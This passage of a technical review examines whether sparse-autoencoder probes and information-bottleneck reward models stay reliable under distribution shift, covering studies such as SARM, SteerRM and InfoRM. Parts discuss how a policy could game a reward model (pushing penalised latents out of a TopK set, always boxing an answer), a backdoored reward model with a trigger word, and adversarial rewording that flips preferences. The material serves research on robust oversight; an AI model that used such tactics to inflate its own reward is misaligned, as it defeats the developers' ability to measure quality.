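On held-out data from the usual source, the loss from using the original autoencoder was 0.002, which a developer could reasonably have ignored. Under shift, the loss was about 27 times larger. The part of the activations that the autoencoder discarded seemed useless for this task until the requests changed, and no choice of latents could have recovered it.

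The dense probe already scored 0.999, though, so the experiment could show that a bottleneck does harm but had almost no room to show that it helps. Smith and colleagues had also removed the clearest spurious features and standardised the formatting before training any of the final probes. One of the latents that best separated the two sources was for question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. The sources also differed in some formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets.

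The cleaning presumably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned these cues, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the comparison slightly against sparse features. But it probably helped the sparse probes too, since a probe that picks latents by their average difference would have picked the question-mark latent early. The autoencoder was useful here because people read its latents and then changed the data, which is different from restricting the probe to those latents.

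Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research found that dense probes detected deception better than sparse ones. Both tests used fixed texts, and the harmful-intent test used users' prompts rather than responses from a policy.

### 113 datasets

One task can be unrepresentative, so Kantamneni and colleagues assembled datasets for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. They compared sparse probes with five kinds of probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression, principal-component regression and small neural networks.

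To imitate a developer's decision, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score on each dataset and recorded its test score, once with sparse probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. Sparse probes also showed no benefit over logistic regression in a direct comparison on randomly mislabelled data.

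Choosing the best method by validation score matters. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by the two lead authors, reports that sparse probes at first seemed to outperform other methods on some very noisy datasets, but this advantage disappeared once the two stopped picking the best method by its test score.

Sparse probes did better when they were less restricted. Their results improved when they used more latents and when the autoencoder allowed more latents to be active at once. The total number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered.

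Eight of the datasets also had a shifted version with 300 test examples. Two used more extreme examples of grammar and entailment tasks, three changed the language, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. Sparse probes often transferred worse than logistic regression, which was better overall.

### Why the sparse probes failed under shift

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious latents caused the sparse probes' poor performance under distribution shift. They took three shifted tasks on which the probes did badly and kept the top eight latents for each. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to mark down anything likely to be spurious. If spurious latents were the problem, a probe on the most relevant latents should beat a probe on all eight.

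Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on a task about the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a question-answering task. The paper contradicts itself on the remaining task, identifying politicians. The main text reports that pruning increased AUROC by 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix reports that pruning failed, so the change was presumably a decrease.

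Even the two gains were small. With 300 test examples, an AUROC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Both gains were also much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, which suggests that spurious latents were not the main problem.

The living-room task gives a better explanation. The description of its best latent, mentions of living rooms or parlours, matched the task, and the latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test data. On the shifted test, which translated the sentences into French, its AUROC was 0.64. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on its equivalents in 15 other languages, and it was not active at all on the French. It tracked theSAE probe's intended concept rather than a spurious one, but responded most strongly to it in English, the only language in the labelled set. A latent could similarly miss a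 quality that a policy learns to express in new words.

The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. The latent described as being about laboratory equipment ranked last for the living-room task but had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648. The description may be wrong, or the French test set may have its own spurious pattern.

Even a probe restricted to one latent could depend almost entirely on a spurious feature such as text length, because some latents also track spurious features closely. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that perfectly identified short texts in a dataset built for that purpose. The same latent reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on three datasets meant to test for the topic of news stories, and they concluded that it was separating the texts by length. On a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent that was active mostly on punctuation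 reached 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

### Uneven transfer in answerability

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for single latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information provided. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, to find the latents, then tested them on four other kinds of question. On SQuAD, a dense probe reached about 90% accuracy and the best latents reached about 80%.

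Neither the sparse autoencoder latents nor the dense probe transferred consistently. In a late layer of Gemma 2, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations with known or unknown variables. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on another set of passages. Some also did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer considerably worse in many cases, even though the task was nominally the same.

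Heindrich and colleagues found latents in an earlier layer that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but a search on SQuAD had not selected them. In the deception experiments with principal components, too, a useful subset existed but the training data did not identify it. Adding more latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

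Limiting a probe to a single latent is an extreme restriction. The celebrity result is one of the few cases where a restricted probe clearly transferred better than a dense one, but a developer would have needed labels from the celebrity questions to know which latent to trust.

### New combinations of known concepts

French text about living rooms presents a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that dense linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail under a different shift, in which every concept is familiar but the combination is new.

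Their argument depends on *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has activations by giving them overlapping directions. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once. Suppose that three concepts share two activations, with directions

$$(1,0), \qquad (0,1), \qquad (-1,-1),$$

and that each active concept has a strength between 0 and 1. A probe has to detect when concept A, with direction $(1,0)$, is stronger than 0.5. In the training data, concept B, with direction $(0,1)$, appears in every text, together with either A or C. The rule "the first activation is above 0.5" is then always right.

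Now a text combines A at strength 0.9 with C at strength 0.8, which gives activations of $(0.1, -0.8)$, and the rule misses A. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule misses three quarters of the positive cases in this new combination. The activations still contain the information needed to detect A, because A and C are the only pair that can produce $(0.1, -0.8)$ with positive strengths. Finding a sparse explanation for each text separately would recover A's strength of 0.9.

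Barin-Pacela and colleagues use known theory to estimate the size of the problem. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a search for sparse explanations needs roughly 920 activations, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but a typical layer has 4,096 activations, well between the two.

In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, such a search reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it used the true concept directions. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% in settings with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the linear probe when there were many more concepts. The latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, and more training data did not help them. Replacing the encoder with a search did not help either, because the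 autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

This failure seems relevant to a policy in training, which may well write text combining features that did not occur together in the labelled set, such as a careful tone and careless reasoning. But the evidence for the failure comes only from simulations. On ordinary held-out text from eight classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, the dense probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

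Even the simulations are not evidence for using fewer features, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured accuracy by giving a classifier the whole sparse code rather than a handful of its latents. Using the true directions succeeded because it recovered the concepts correctly.

### Results that favour sparse features

The strongest positive results in language models come from probes that use all the tokens in a text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes on max-pooled latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biological misuse. Heindrich and colleagues note that these probes also transferred well to other languages, though they could perform worse when the training sets differed in format.

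Kantamneni and colleagues question the raw-activation baseline that Bricken and colleagues used. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations in the same way as the autoencoder features, by taking the maximum of each one over the text. An individual activation usually has no meaning by itself, so its maximum is not very informative, and this kind of pooling worked poorly in the later tests.

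On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on last-token latents beat the raw-activation baselines only 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%. They then added a dense probe that learns how to weight tokens, and chose between last-token and pooled versions of both methods by validation score. The sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from reading the whole text, which a dense probe can also do. In experiments with Gemini misuse probes, the rule for combining tokens also made a very large difference.

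Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported that sparse autoencoder probes outperformed baselines on safety-related classification. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, those baselines read a single token, while the sparse autoencoder probes pooled many. The probes also used the full dictionary, so they were not k-sparse. They were instead restricted to treating each latent as on or off, which made performance worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it in their own tests.

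*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, reporting higher accuracy on images from a shifted distribution with sparse features than with the models' original embeddings. It also compares sparse features with several ways of fine-tuning the whole model. Sparse features may do better than the embeddings because some latents cover broad categories. In one vision model, 479 latents matched a broad category almost completely, while only 6 random directions and none of the original features did. A latent that covers a whole category should be less vulnerable to a change of form than one tied to an English phrase.

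Better autoencoders may help in language models too. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that, in two small models, a masked training objective raised average AUROC over ordinary sparse autoencoders on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. This gain does not by itself put sparse autoencoder probes ahead of dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend across eight earlier autoencoder designs in ordinary conditions.

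They also found a case where sparsity seemed to resist bad labels. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels checked. On these disputed sentences, a single latent matched the majority vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which matched it considerably more often than the dense probe. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so those that did better on the disputed sentences must have done worse on the rest. That might sometimes be a good trade for preference data, where annotators make systematic mistakes.

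### What the negative results show

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the harmful-intent and the 113-dataset studies, publicly disagreed with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, about how to interpret the results. Nanda argued that a complete and clean decomposition into concepts should have worked better. Developers care about harmful intent, and the clear gap between sparse and dense probes suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He reasoned that either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoders are not good enough to find it. He added that the probing results were only one of several reasons he was pessimistic about the technique.

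Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might give no advantage in such a test. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. This is a claim about classification, and he already considered the arguments for it fairly weak.

If Marks is right, the experiments are direct evidence against using fewer features to make a scorer more reliable. If the autoencoders caused the failures, restricting the scorer to better features might still work. The harmful-intent experiment gives some support to the second explanation, since probes on the reconstruction lost 0.048 under shift without any limit on the number of latents. But flawed autoencoders would explain the living-room latent's failure only if a better autoencoder would have had a single latent that covered the phrase in every language.

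Readers of the two studies suggested other reasons why a probe on a few latents could do worse than a dense probe, even with a perfect autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, and a concept may have a clean latent only in some other layer. A dense probe can compensate by combining many weak signals, which a probe on a few latents can't do. A co-author agreed in principle that using a single layer favoured dense probes, but expected the effect to be small. Readers also suggested that some concepts may consist of many smaller ones, in which case a few latents would not be enough.

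Another reader pointed out that a latent might track the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the concept behind the labels. The latent would then describe the model accurately but classify text slightly wrong. This is a drawback for a scorer, because the developer wants to reward text that meets their own standard of quality, not text that matches the model's nearest concept.

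### Letting people choose the latents

Marks criticises only automatic sparsity, where a statistic or a penalty picks the latents. He considers it a fair test of interpretability when people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Their understanding adds information that the labels do not contain. For example, someone who knows that a probe should recognise harmful intent can rule out the question-mark latent even if it predicts every label correctly.

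His main example is SHIFT, in which a person reviews the latents behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues applied it to Bias in Bios, a task based on short biographies in which gender was a spurious clue. SHIFT removed the influence of gender without labelled data that separated gender from the intended answer.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that the task is easier than it looked, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also produces an unbiased probe. Removing 10 latents from the model's initial word representations worked better than removing all 45 selected latents from later layers. A probe that used no language model was similarly accurate. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks accepts that the result makes him less confident that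 SHIFT will work on harder cases.

The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues is a small automated version of the same idea, with language models in place of people, and its gains were modest. It started with only eight latents, already selected using a statistic, so the reviewing model could discard bad latents but not add better ones. A person searching the whole dictionary would have more to choose from, but reading 131,000 descriptions is impractical, and some are wrong.

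People can also use what they learn from latents to fix the labelled set, as Smith and colleagues did, and then train a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that finding flaws in the data does not strictly require an autoencoder. They ran a dense probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same punctuation cue in the human-versus-AI data. The autoencoder made such flaws quicker to spot, and it might also reveal the second or third most important cue, which a single dense score could hide.

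Marks expects having people select features to be most valuable when nobody can collect data that separates the intended feature from the spurious one. For example, a model might be telling users what it believes or what they believe. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpreting the model. Sycophancy may be such a case, since Fein and colleagues found it hard to separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with incorrect ones in a reward model's activations. But if the activations barely distinguish the two, an autoencoder trained on them may not have separate latents for a person to choose between.

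## Reward models built on sparse features

Several groups have put sparse autoencoders inside reward models, so that the score depends on the autoencoder's latents. There is good evidence that this makes the score easier for people to inspect, mixed evidence that it improves accuracy on benchmarks, and very thin evidence that the score stays reliable on text from a policy trained to raise it.

### A score that adds up latents

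*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main design, SARM, and builds it from a Llama 3 model in two stages.

They first train a TopK autoencoder on the model's middle layer, using about a billion tokens of web text. They train it only on the last token of each sentence, because they want latents that capture the meaning of whole sentences rather than single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 latents, of which 192 are active at a time.

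They then discard every layer above the middle one, freeze the encoder and attach a linear head to the latents. Training on 80,000 preference pairs adjusts the head and the layers below the encoder. The score uses the latents at the last token of the response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x,y).$$

At most 192 terms contribute to any score, and a developer can list them. Editing the model is also simple, because multiplying $w_i$ by a constant $c$ changes a response's score by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, which is zero wherever latent $i$ is inactive. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weight of the latent most closely associated with safety. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 and hardly changed for other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts. They report the shift in scores but not whether the edited model ranked more responses correctly.

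SARM's bottleneck is looser than it looks, because the limit of 192 applies only to a single text. As with a fixed projection, the trainable layers below the encoder can also learn to pass length or anything else through the bottleneck, and training them may change what a latent means. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the latents after this training, so the descriptions at least apply to the finished model.

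### What the benchmark gain comes from

The table compares the accuracy of SARM and Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary scalar reward model, on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B's developers also released SARM's preference data. In the last row, a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size replaces SARM's encoder.

| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
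|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| SARM with a random layer | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |

Most of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from the ties category, which covers questions with several acceptable answers. SARM is behind on factuality and safety.

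The random layer is probably the better comparison, because Skywork also has twice as many layers. If the random layer had no TopK step, the model using it is close to an ordinary reward model cut off at the middle layer, and the pretrained latents add about five points.

The gain does not seem to come from using fewer features, however. On a 3-billion-parameter base model, increasing the number of active latents from 48 to 240 raised overall accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.9%. If a tight limit removed spurious features, the tightest setting should have done best. The pretrained encoder may instead help by giving the reward model a good representation to start from.

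All of these tests used fixed responses, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against SARM. The TopK step might give a policy a new way to raise its score. It keeps only the 192 strongest latents, so a response could avoid a penalty by activating other latents strongly enough to push the penalised one out of the top 192.

### Suppressing latents tied to format

*SteerRM* identifies style latents by comparing two versions of 500 answers written by a language model, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text with the same words. From the first ten layers, it selects the ten latents that rise most strongly and consistently with formatting. It then sets them to zero and replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

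RM-Bench can measure the effect because it varies which answer is better formatted. The correct answer is better formatted in the easy portion, the wrong answer is in the hard portion, and the two have matching formatting in the normal portion. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models. Its last row shows a version that uses no autoencoder and instead subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations.

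| | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| Ten latents suppressed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

Suppressing the latents hardly changed overall accuracy, because it improved accuracy on hard pairs but reduced it on easy ones. That trade-off can still be worthwhile, because a policy trained on a reward that favours formatting will tend to produce well-formatted wrong answers. Accuracy on the hard pairs is therefore probably a better indicator than average accuracy of how the reward model will perform on that policy's text. The hard pairs are only a guess at what the policy would write, though, since no policy in training wrote the responses.

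*SteerRM* concludes that debiasing needs sparse latents, but its baseline without them was weak. That baseline subtracted the same full-strength difference from every text, formatted or not. In the Skywork model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones, as would happen if the model had switched to preferring plain text. Fein and colleagues also worked without an autoencoder, but removed only each text's own component along the bias directions, and lost less than a point on RewardBench 2.

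Latents chosen on one reward model did not transfer safely to another, even when the two shared a base model. Suppressing the latents found in Skywork raised the Tulu reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its accuracy on normal pairs, where formatting can't help, fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Suppressing latents selected on Tulu itself raised overall accuracy to 68.1%. Some of the Skywork latents must have carried information about content in Tulu. One that *SteerRM* lists is active on headings and code blocks in software documentation, and its automatic description covers only software installation and usage.

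### Rewording that flips a preference

A policy's wording changes as it trains, so a reliable scorer should give about the same score to two wordings of the same answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a group at ETH Zürich, tests this by having GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the words that most affect the score, keeping the meaning, to try to reverse the reward model's preference. Across four reward models, this succeeded on 31% to 53% of the pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset that the model had ranked correctly.

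The group then tried two repairs on the reward models. One subtracts a multiple of the average difference between reworded and original activations. The other suppresses the 200 latents that rose most with rewording and, like *SteerRM*, passes on the reconstruction. By construction, the unrepaired models were right on all the original pairs and wrong on all the reworded ones. Each table cell gives the raw-activation result, then the SAE result.

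| Reward model | Reworded pairs now right | Original pairs still right | RewardBench 2 (unrepaired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, version 2 | 8.0%, 29.5% | 93.2%, 85.8% | 87.0%, 81.4% (87.0%) |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B, version 2 | 28.6%, 44.0% | 79.8%, 76.8% | 82.9%, 59.6% (83.0%) |
| Beaver-7B | 19.4%, 25.5% | 92.3%, 92.3% | 26.9%, 28.4% (27.8%) |
| Poisoned-7B | 31.6%, 35.4% | 91.8%, 84.8% | 41.0%, 41.2% (41.8%) |

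Suppressing latents fixed more of the reworded pairs in every model, but it broke more of the original pairs in three of the four. On TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, however, it fixed 14.3% of the reworded pairs for Beaver-7B, while the raw version fixed 28.6%.

The most informative result in the table is the Qwen model's 23-point drop on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy hardly changed on safety, from 92.0% to 93.1%, but fell from 73.2% to 37.2% on maths. The group had trained the autoencoder on HH conversations, which are largely about helpfulness and harm. Overall accuracy was between 57.9% and 59.8% whichever latents they suppressed, so the reconstruction probably caused the drop. The reconstruction seems to have kept the information that mattered for text like the autoencoder's training data and lost much of the rest. Smith and colleagues saw a milder version of this with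 harmful requests, where the reconstruction lost almost nothing until the requests changed.

The 200 selected latents also probably had little to do with rewording. In the poisoned model, suppressing them fixed 35.4% of the reworded pairs, while suppressing 200 random latents fixed 34.8%. The search stopped as soon as a preference flipped, so many of these pairs were presumably near ties that any disturbance could flip back.

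Suppressing the selected latents did help against a backdoor. The poisoned model had been trained to reverse its preferences whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. Suppressing the selected latents repaired 95.1% of those reversals, compared with 14.1% for random latents and 0.8% for the raw method. Suppression works well when a fault is concentrated in a few latents, as a planted trigger is, whereas the effect of rewording is spread over many.

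A third repair was a linear correction trained on all the latents and added to the original score. It fixed between 20.5% and 65.3% of the reworded HH pairs without lowering any model's accuracy on RewardBench 2. In the poisoned model it fixed 26.6%, while the same correction trained on raw activations fixed 18.6%. Latents can therefore be useful inputs to a score, but this repair is not a bottleneck, because it adds a path to the score without restricting the existing one.

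Latents were much better than raw activations for detecting that a pair had been reworded. For the Llama model, a classifier on latents was 94.6% accurate, compared with 50.9% for one on raw activations. When Claude reworded the pairs instead of GPT-4o, the accuracies were 72.5% and 53.5%. The classifier on latents had presumably learned to rely partly on GPT-4o's style.

The search for rewordings tests a scorer harder than an ordinary benchmark does, and in that respect it resembles training. But the group ran the search only against the unrepaired models, whereas training would keep optimizing the policy against the repaired score. They leave the use of these latents during reinforcement learning to future work.

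### Neurons that predict success

A language model may already hold information about reward in a few neurons, without any autoencoder. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The AUROC stayed about the same even when fewer than 1% of the activations remained. They call the remaining neurons *value neurons*.

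The positions of these neurons are fairly stable. Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained further by reinforcement learning shared about 44% of their top 1% of neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The sets found on two collections of maths problems and one of science questions also overlapped much more than expected by chance.

The probe's predictions transfer less impressively across datasets than the positions of the value neurons do. A probe trained on MATH500, a set of competition problems, predicted success on school maths questions with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length alone. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the AUROC was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both datasets. The comparison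 with the linear probe does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the value probe is nonlinear and Xu and colleagues report its results at whichever level of pruning worked best.

When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while its recall of facts barely changed. The model's reasoning evidently depends on these activations, but that would not make them a sound reward. Xu and colleagues consider the result preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually large activations.

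Xu and colleagues also tried a related probe on text as the model wrote it. The probe predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer. Using it to pick the best of four continuations at every paragraph gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for random picks. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a test on policy text. However, choosing among four continuations is mild selection, and the model's weights never changed. The paper describes no pruning for this search, so the search may not have used the restriction. Xu and colleagues expect the probes may need refreshing when the policy changes substantially, and they have not tested open-ended writing, where no answer key supplies the reward.

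### Good reasoning or finished answers

A latent can be easy to interpret without tracking quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public set of reinforcement-learning outputs and trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for them. They kept the latents that individually separated the two groups. On those latents, the groups formed clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). Two of the latents were easy to describe, with one active on mathematical symbols and the other on words such as "formula", "remember" and "must".

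The controls suggest that these are not latents for good reasoning, although they look like it. The silhouette score on all 16,384 latents was 0.005, so much of the clustering came from selecting latents on the same data. No latent in a public autoencoder trained on ordinary text passed the selection threshold. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. One that used only three features of the solution's form reached 0.70: its length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it put a final answer in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones.

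Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly track whether a solution is complete. Surface features clearly account for much of what the latents track, but completeness may not be the main one. The 0.70 had a spread of 0.20, and the word-frequency classifier still reached 0.83 in cross-validation after they deleted digits and answer-format words.

Completeness is part of quality, which makes it risky to reward. In this set, about 3% of solutions without a boxed answer are high-reward, compared with 59% of those with one. A latent that detects finished answers would therefore help a scorer on early policy text, where some solutions break off. But the policy can soon learn to box an answer every time. The latent would then add the same amount to the scores of right and wrong solutions, so it would no longer help rank them.

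SARM may have the same problem. GPT-4o described one of its positively weighted latents as concerning calculations and programming, but two of the three example texts Zhang and colleagues give for it end in a boxed answer. Another, described as concerning ethical considerations, is active on a stock closing line that invites further questions. We cannot tell from these descriptions whether the latents respond to the content or to the way an answer ends. A direct test would be to add a box or a polite closing line to a bad answer and check whether the latent's activation rises.

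In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use readable latents to find problems in the data, as Smith and colleagues do, instead of building the latents into the score. They rank the latents by the difference in their response to preferred and rejected answers, have GPT-4o rate how relevant each top latent is to safety, and keep 32. They then drop the preference pairs that score worst on these latents and train an ordinary reward model, which has no bottleneck, on the rest. Removing those pairs improved the model's accuracy on safety.

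The labels need to be read carefully even in this role. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked latent in *SAFER* the maximum rating for safety and described it as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. But its contrast score is 0.59, and under the paper's formula a positive score means the latent is more active in the preferred answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. Perhaps refusals activate it because they mention the harm they are refusing.

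## Reward models with an information bottleneck

A reward model with an information bottleneck learns a noisy compressed code while it learns to predict preferences, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its latents before preference training begins. The reward model's training loss grows with the amount of information the code keeps. Researchers have trained policies against such reward models but have rarely done so with sparse features, so the results for these reward models are more direct evidence on whether a bottleneck keeps a score reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

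### A precedent in imitation learning

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements. A classifier called a *discriminator* learns to tell the character's poses from the recorded ones, and the policy gets more reward for poses that the discriminator classifies as recorded. Training can fail when the discriminator is too accurate, because it then rejects all of the character's early attempts with near certainty, and a slightly better attempt gets hardly more reward than a worse one.

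Peng and colleagues passed each pose through a noisy code and limited the code to less than one bit of information. Telling the two kinds of pose apart without error takes a full bit, so the discriminator could not become perfect. Training raised the penalty on information whenever the code exceeded the limit and lowered it otherwise. The table gives the average error in the character's joint angles, in radians:

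| Discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise added to its input | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Noise added to its last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Noisy code with an information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Noise alone helped less, because a network can learn activations so large that the noise becomes negligible. The information penalty prevents this by raising the loss when activations are large.

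In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues learned a reward from an expert's route through a maze, then used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In the harder of two mazes, where the expert's return was 153, the new policies averaged −0.2 with an ordinary reward, 62 with the noisy code but no information penalty, and 74 with the penalty. The last two figures had standard deviations of 33 and 39 over five runs, so the extra network and its noise may explain most of the gain. In the simpler maze, the information penalty raised the return from −25.5 to −10.0, but a penalty on the discriminator's gradients did just as well without any code, at −9.1.

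The movement results don't apply directly to reward models. The discriminator in those experiments kept learning from the character's latest poses, so it could correct a mistake soon after the policy began to exploit it, which a fixed reward model can't do.

### The InfoRM objective

Miao and colleagues brought the idea to preference learning with a reward model called InfoRM. Let $X$ be a pair of responses, $S$ their codes, and $Y$ the label that records which response people preferred. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much the codes reveal about the label. InfoRM's objective is to maximise

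$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The second term measures how much information the codes carry about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that extra information.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so training uses bounds. The codes depend only on the text, which means that

$$I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y) \le I(X;S).$$

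Replacing the left side with $I(X;S)$ therefore overstates the cost, but only by $I(S;Y)$, which can't exceed one bit because the label has two values. A second bound replaces $I(X;S)$ with the average KL divergence between each response's code and a fixed standard normal distribution. For a code with means $\mu_k$ and noise levels $\sigma_k$, that divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\big).$$

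It is zero when every mean is 0 and every noise level is 1, so that the code is pure noise. The remaining term, $I(S;Y)$, is at least as large as a constant plus the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. With the Bradley-Terry formula for that probability, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(x_w) + \mathrm{KL}(x_l)\big].$$

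Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the noisy codes of the preferred and rejected responses. A linear layer computes each code's means and noise levels from the language model's last activations, and a small neural network $g$ turns a code into a score. Without the code and the penalty, this would be the ordinary reward-model loss.

Miao and colleagues also give a theorem that links lower $I(X;S)$ to better generalisation. It bounds the gap between the loss on the training sample and the expected loss on the distribution the sample came from. The theorem doesn't cover text that a policy writes during its training, which comes from a different distribution.

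### How much information gets through

The code's dimension is the number of entries it has, and $\beta$ sets the training penalty for using them. An unused entry incurs no penalty, because it can remain pure noise.

The loss limits the total KL cost. A code of pure noise has no KL cost and yields a preference loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The best trained model can do no worse than that, so its average KL cost for a pair of responses is at most $0.69/\beta$. This limit is about 5 bits per response with $\beta = 0.1$, 50 with $\beta = 0.01$, and 500 with $\beta = 0.001$. A code with 128 entries must therefore leave most of its capacity unused on the labelled set when $\beta = 0.1$.

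Five bits is far less information than a whole response contains, but it is enough to sort responses into 32 levels by either quality or length.

In their sensitivity tests, Miao and colleagues trained policies with different settings and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting policy. On prompts from Anthropic-Harmless, a set of conversations about harmful requests, 128 entries and $\beta = 0.1$ worked best. Both were the largest values in the ranges the paper lists, so we can't tell from this test whether a stronger penalty would have done better.

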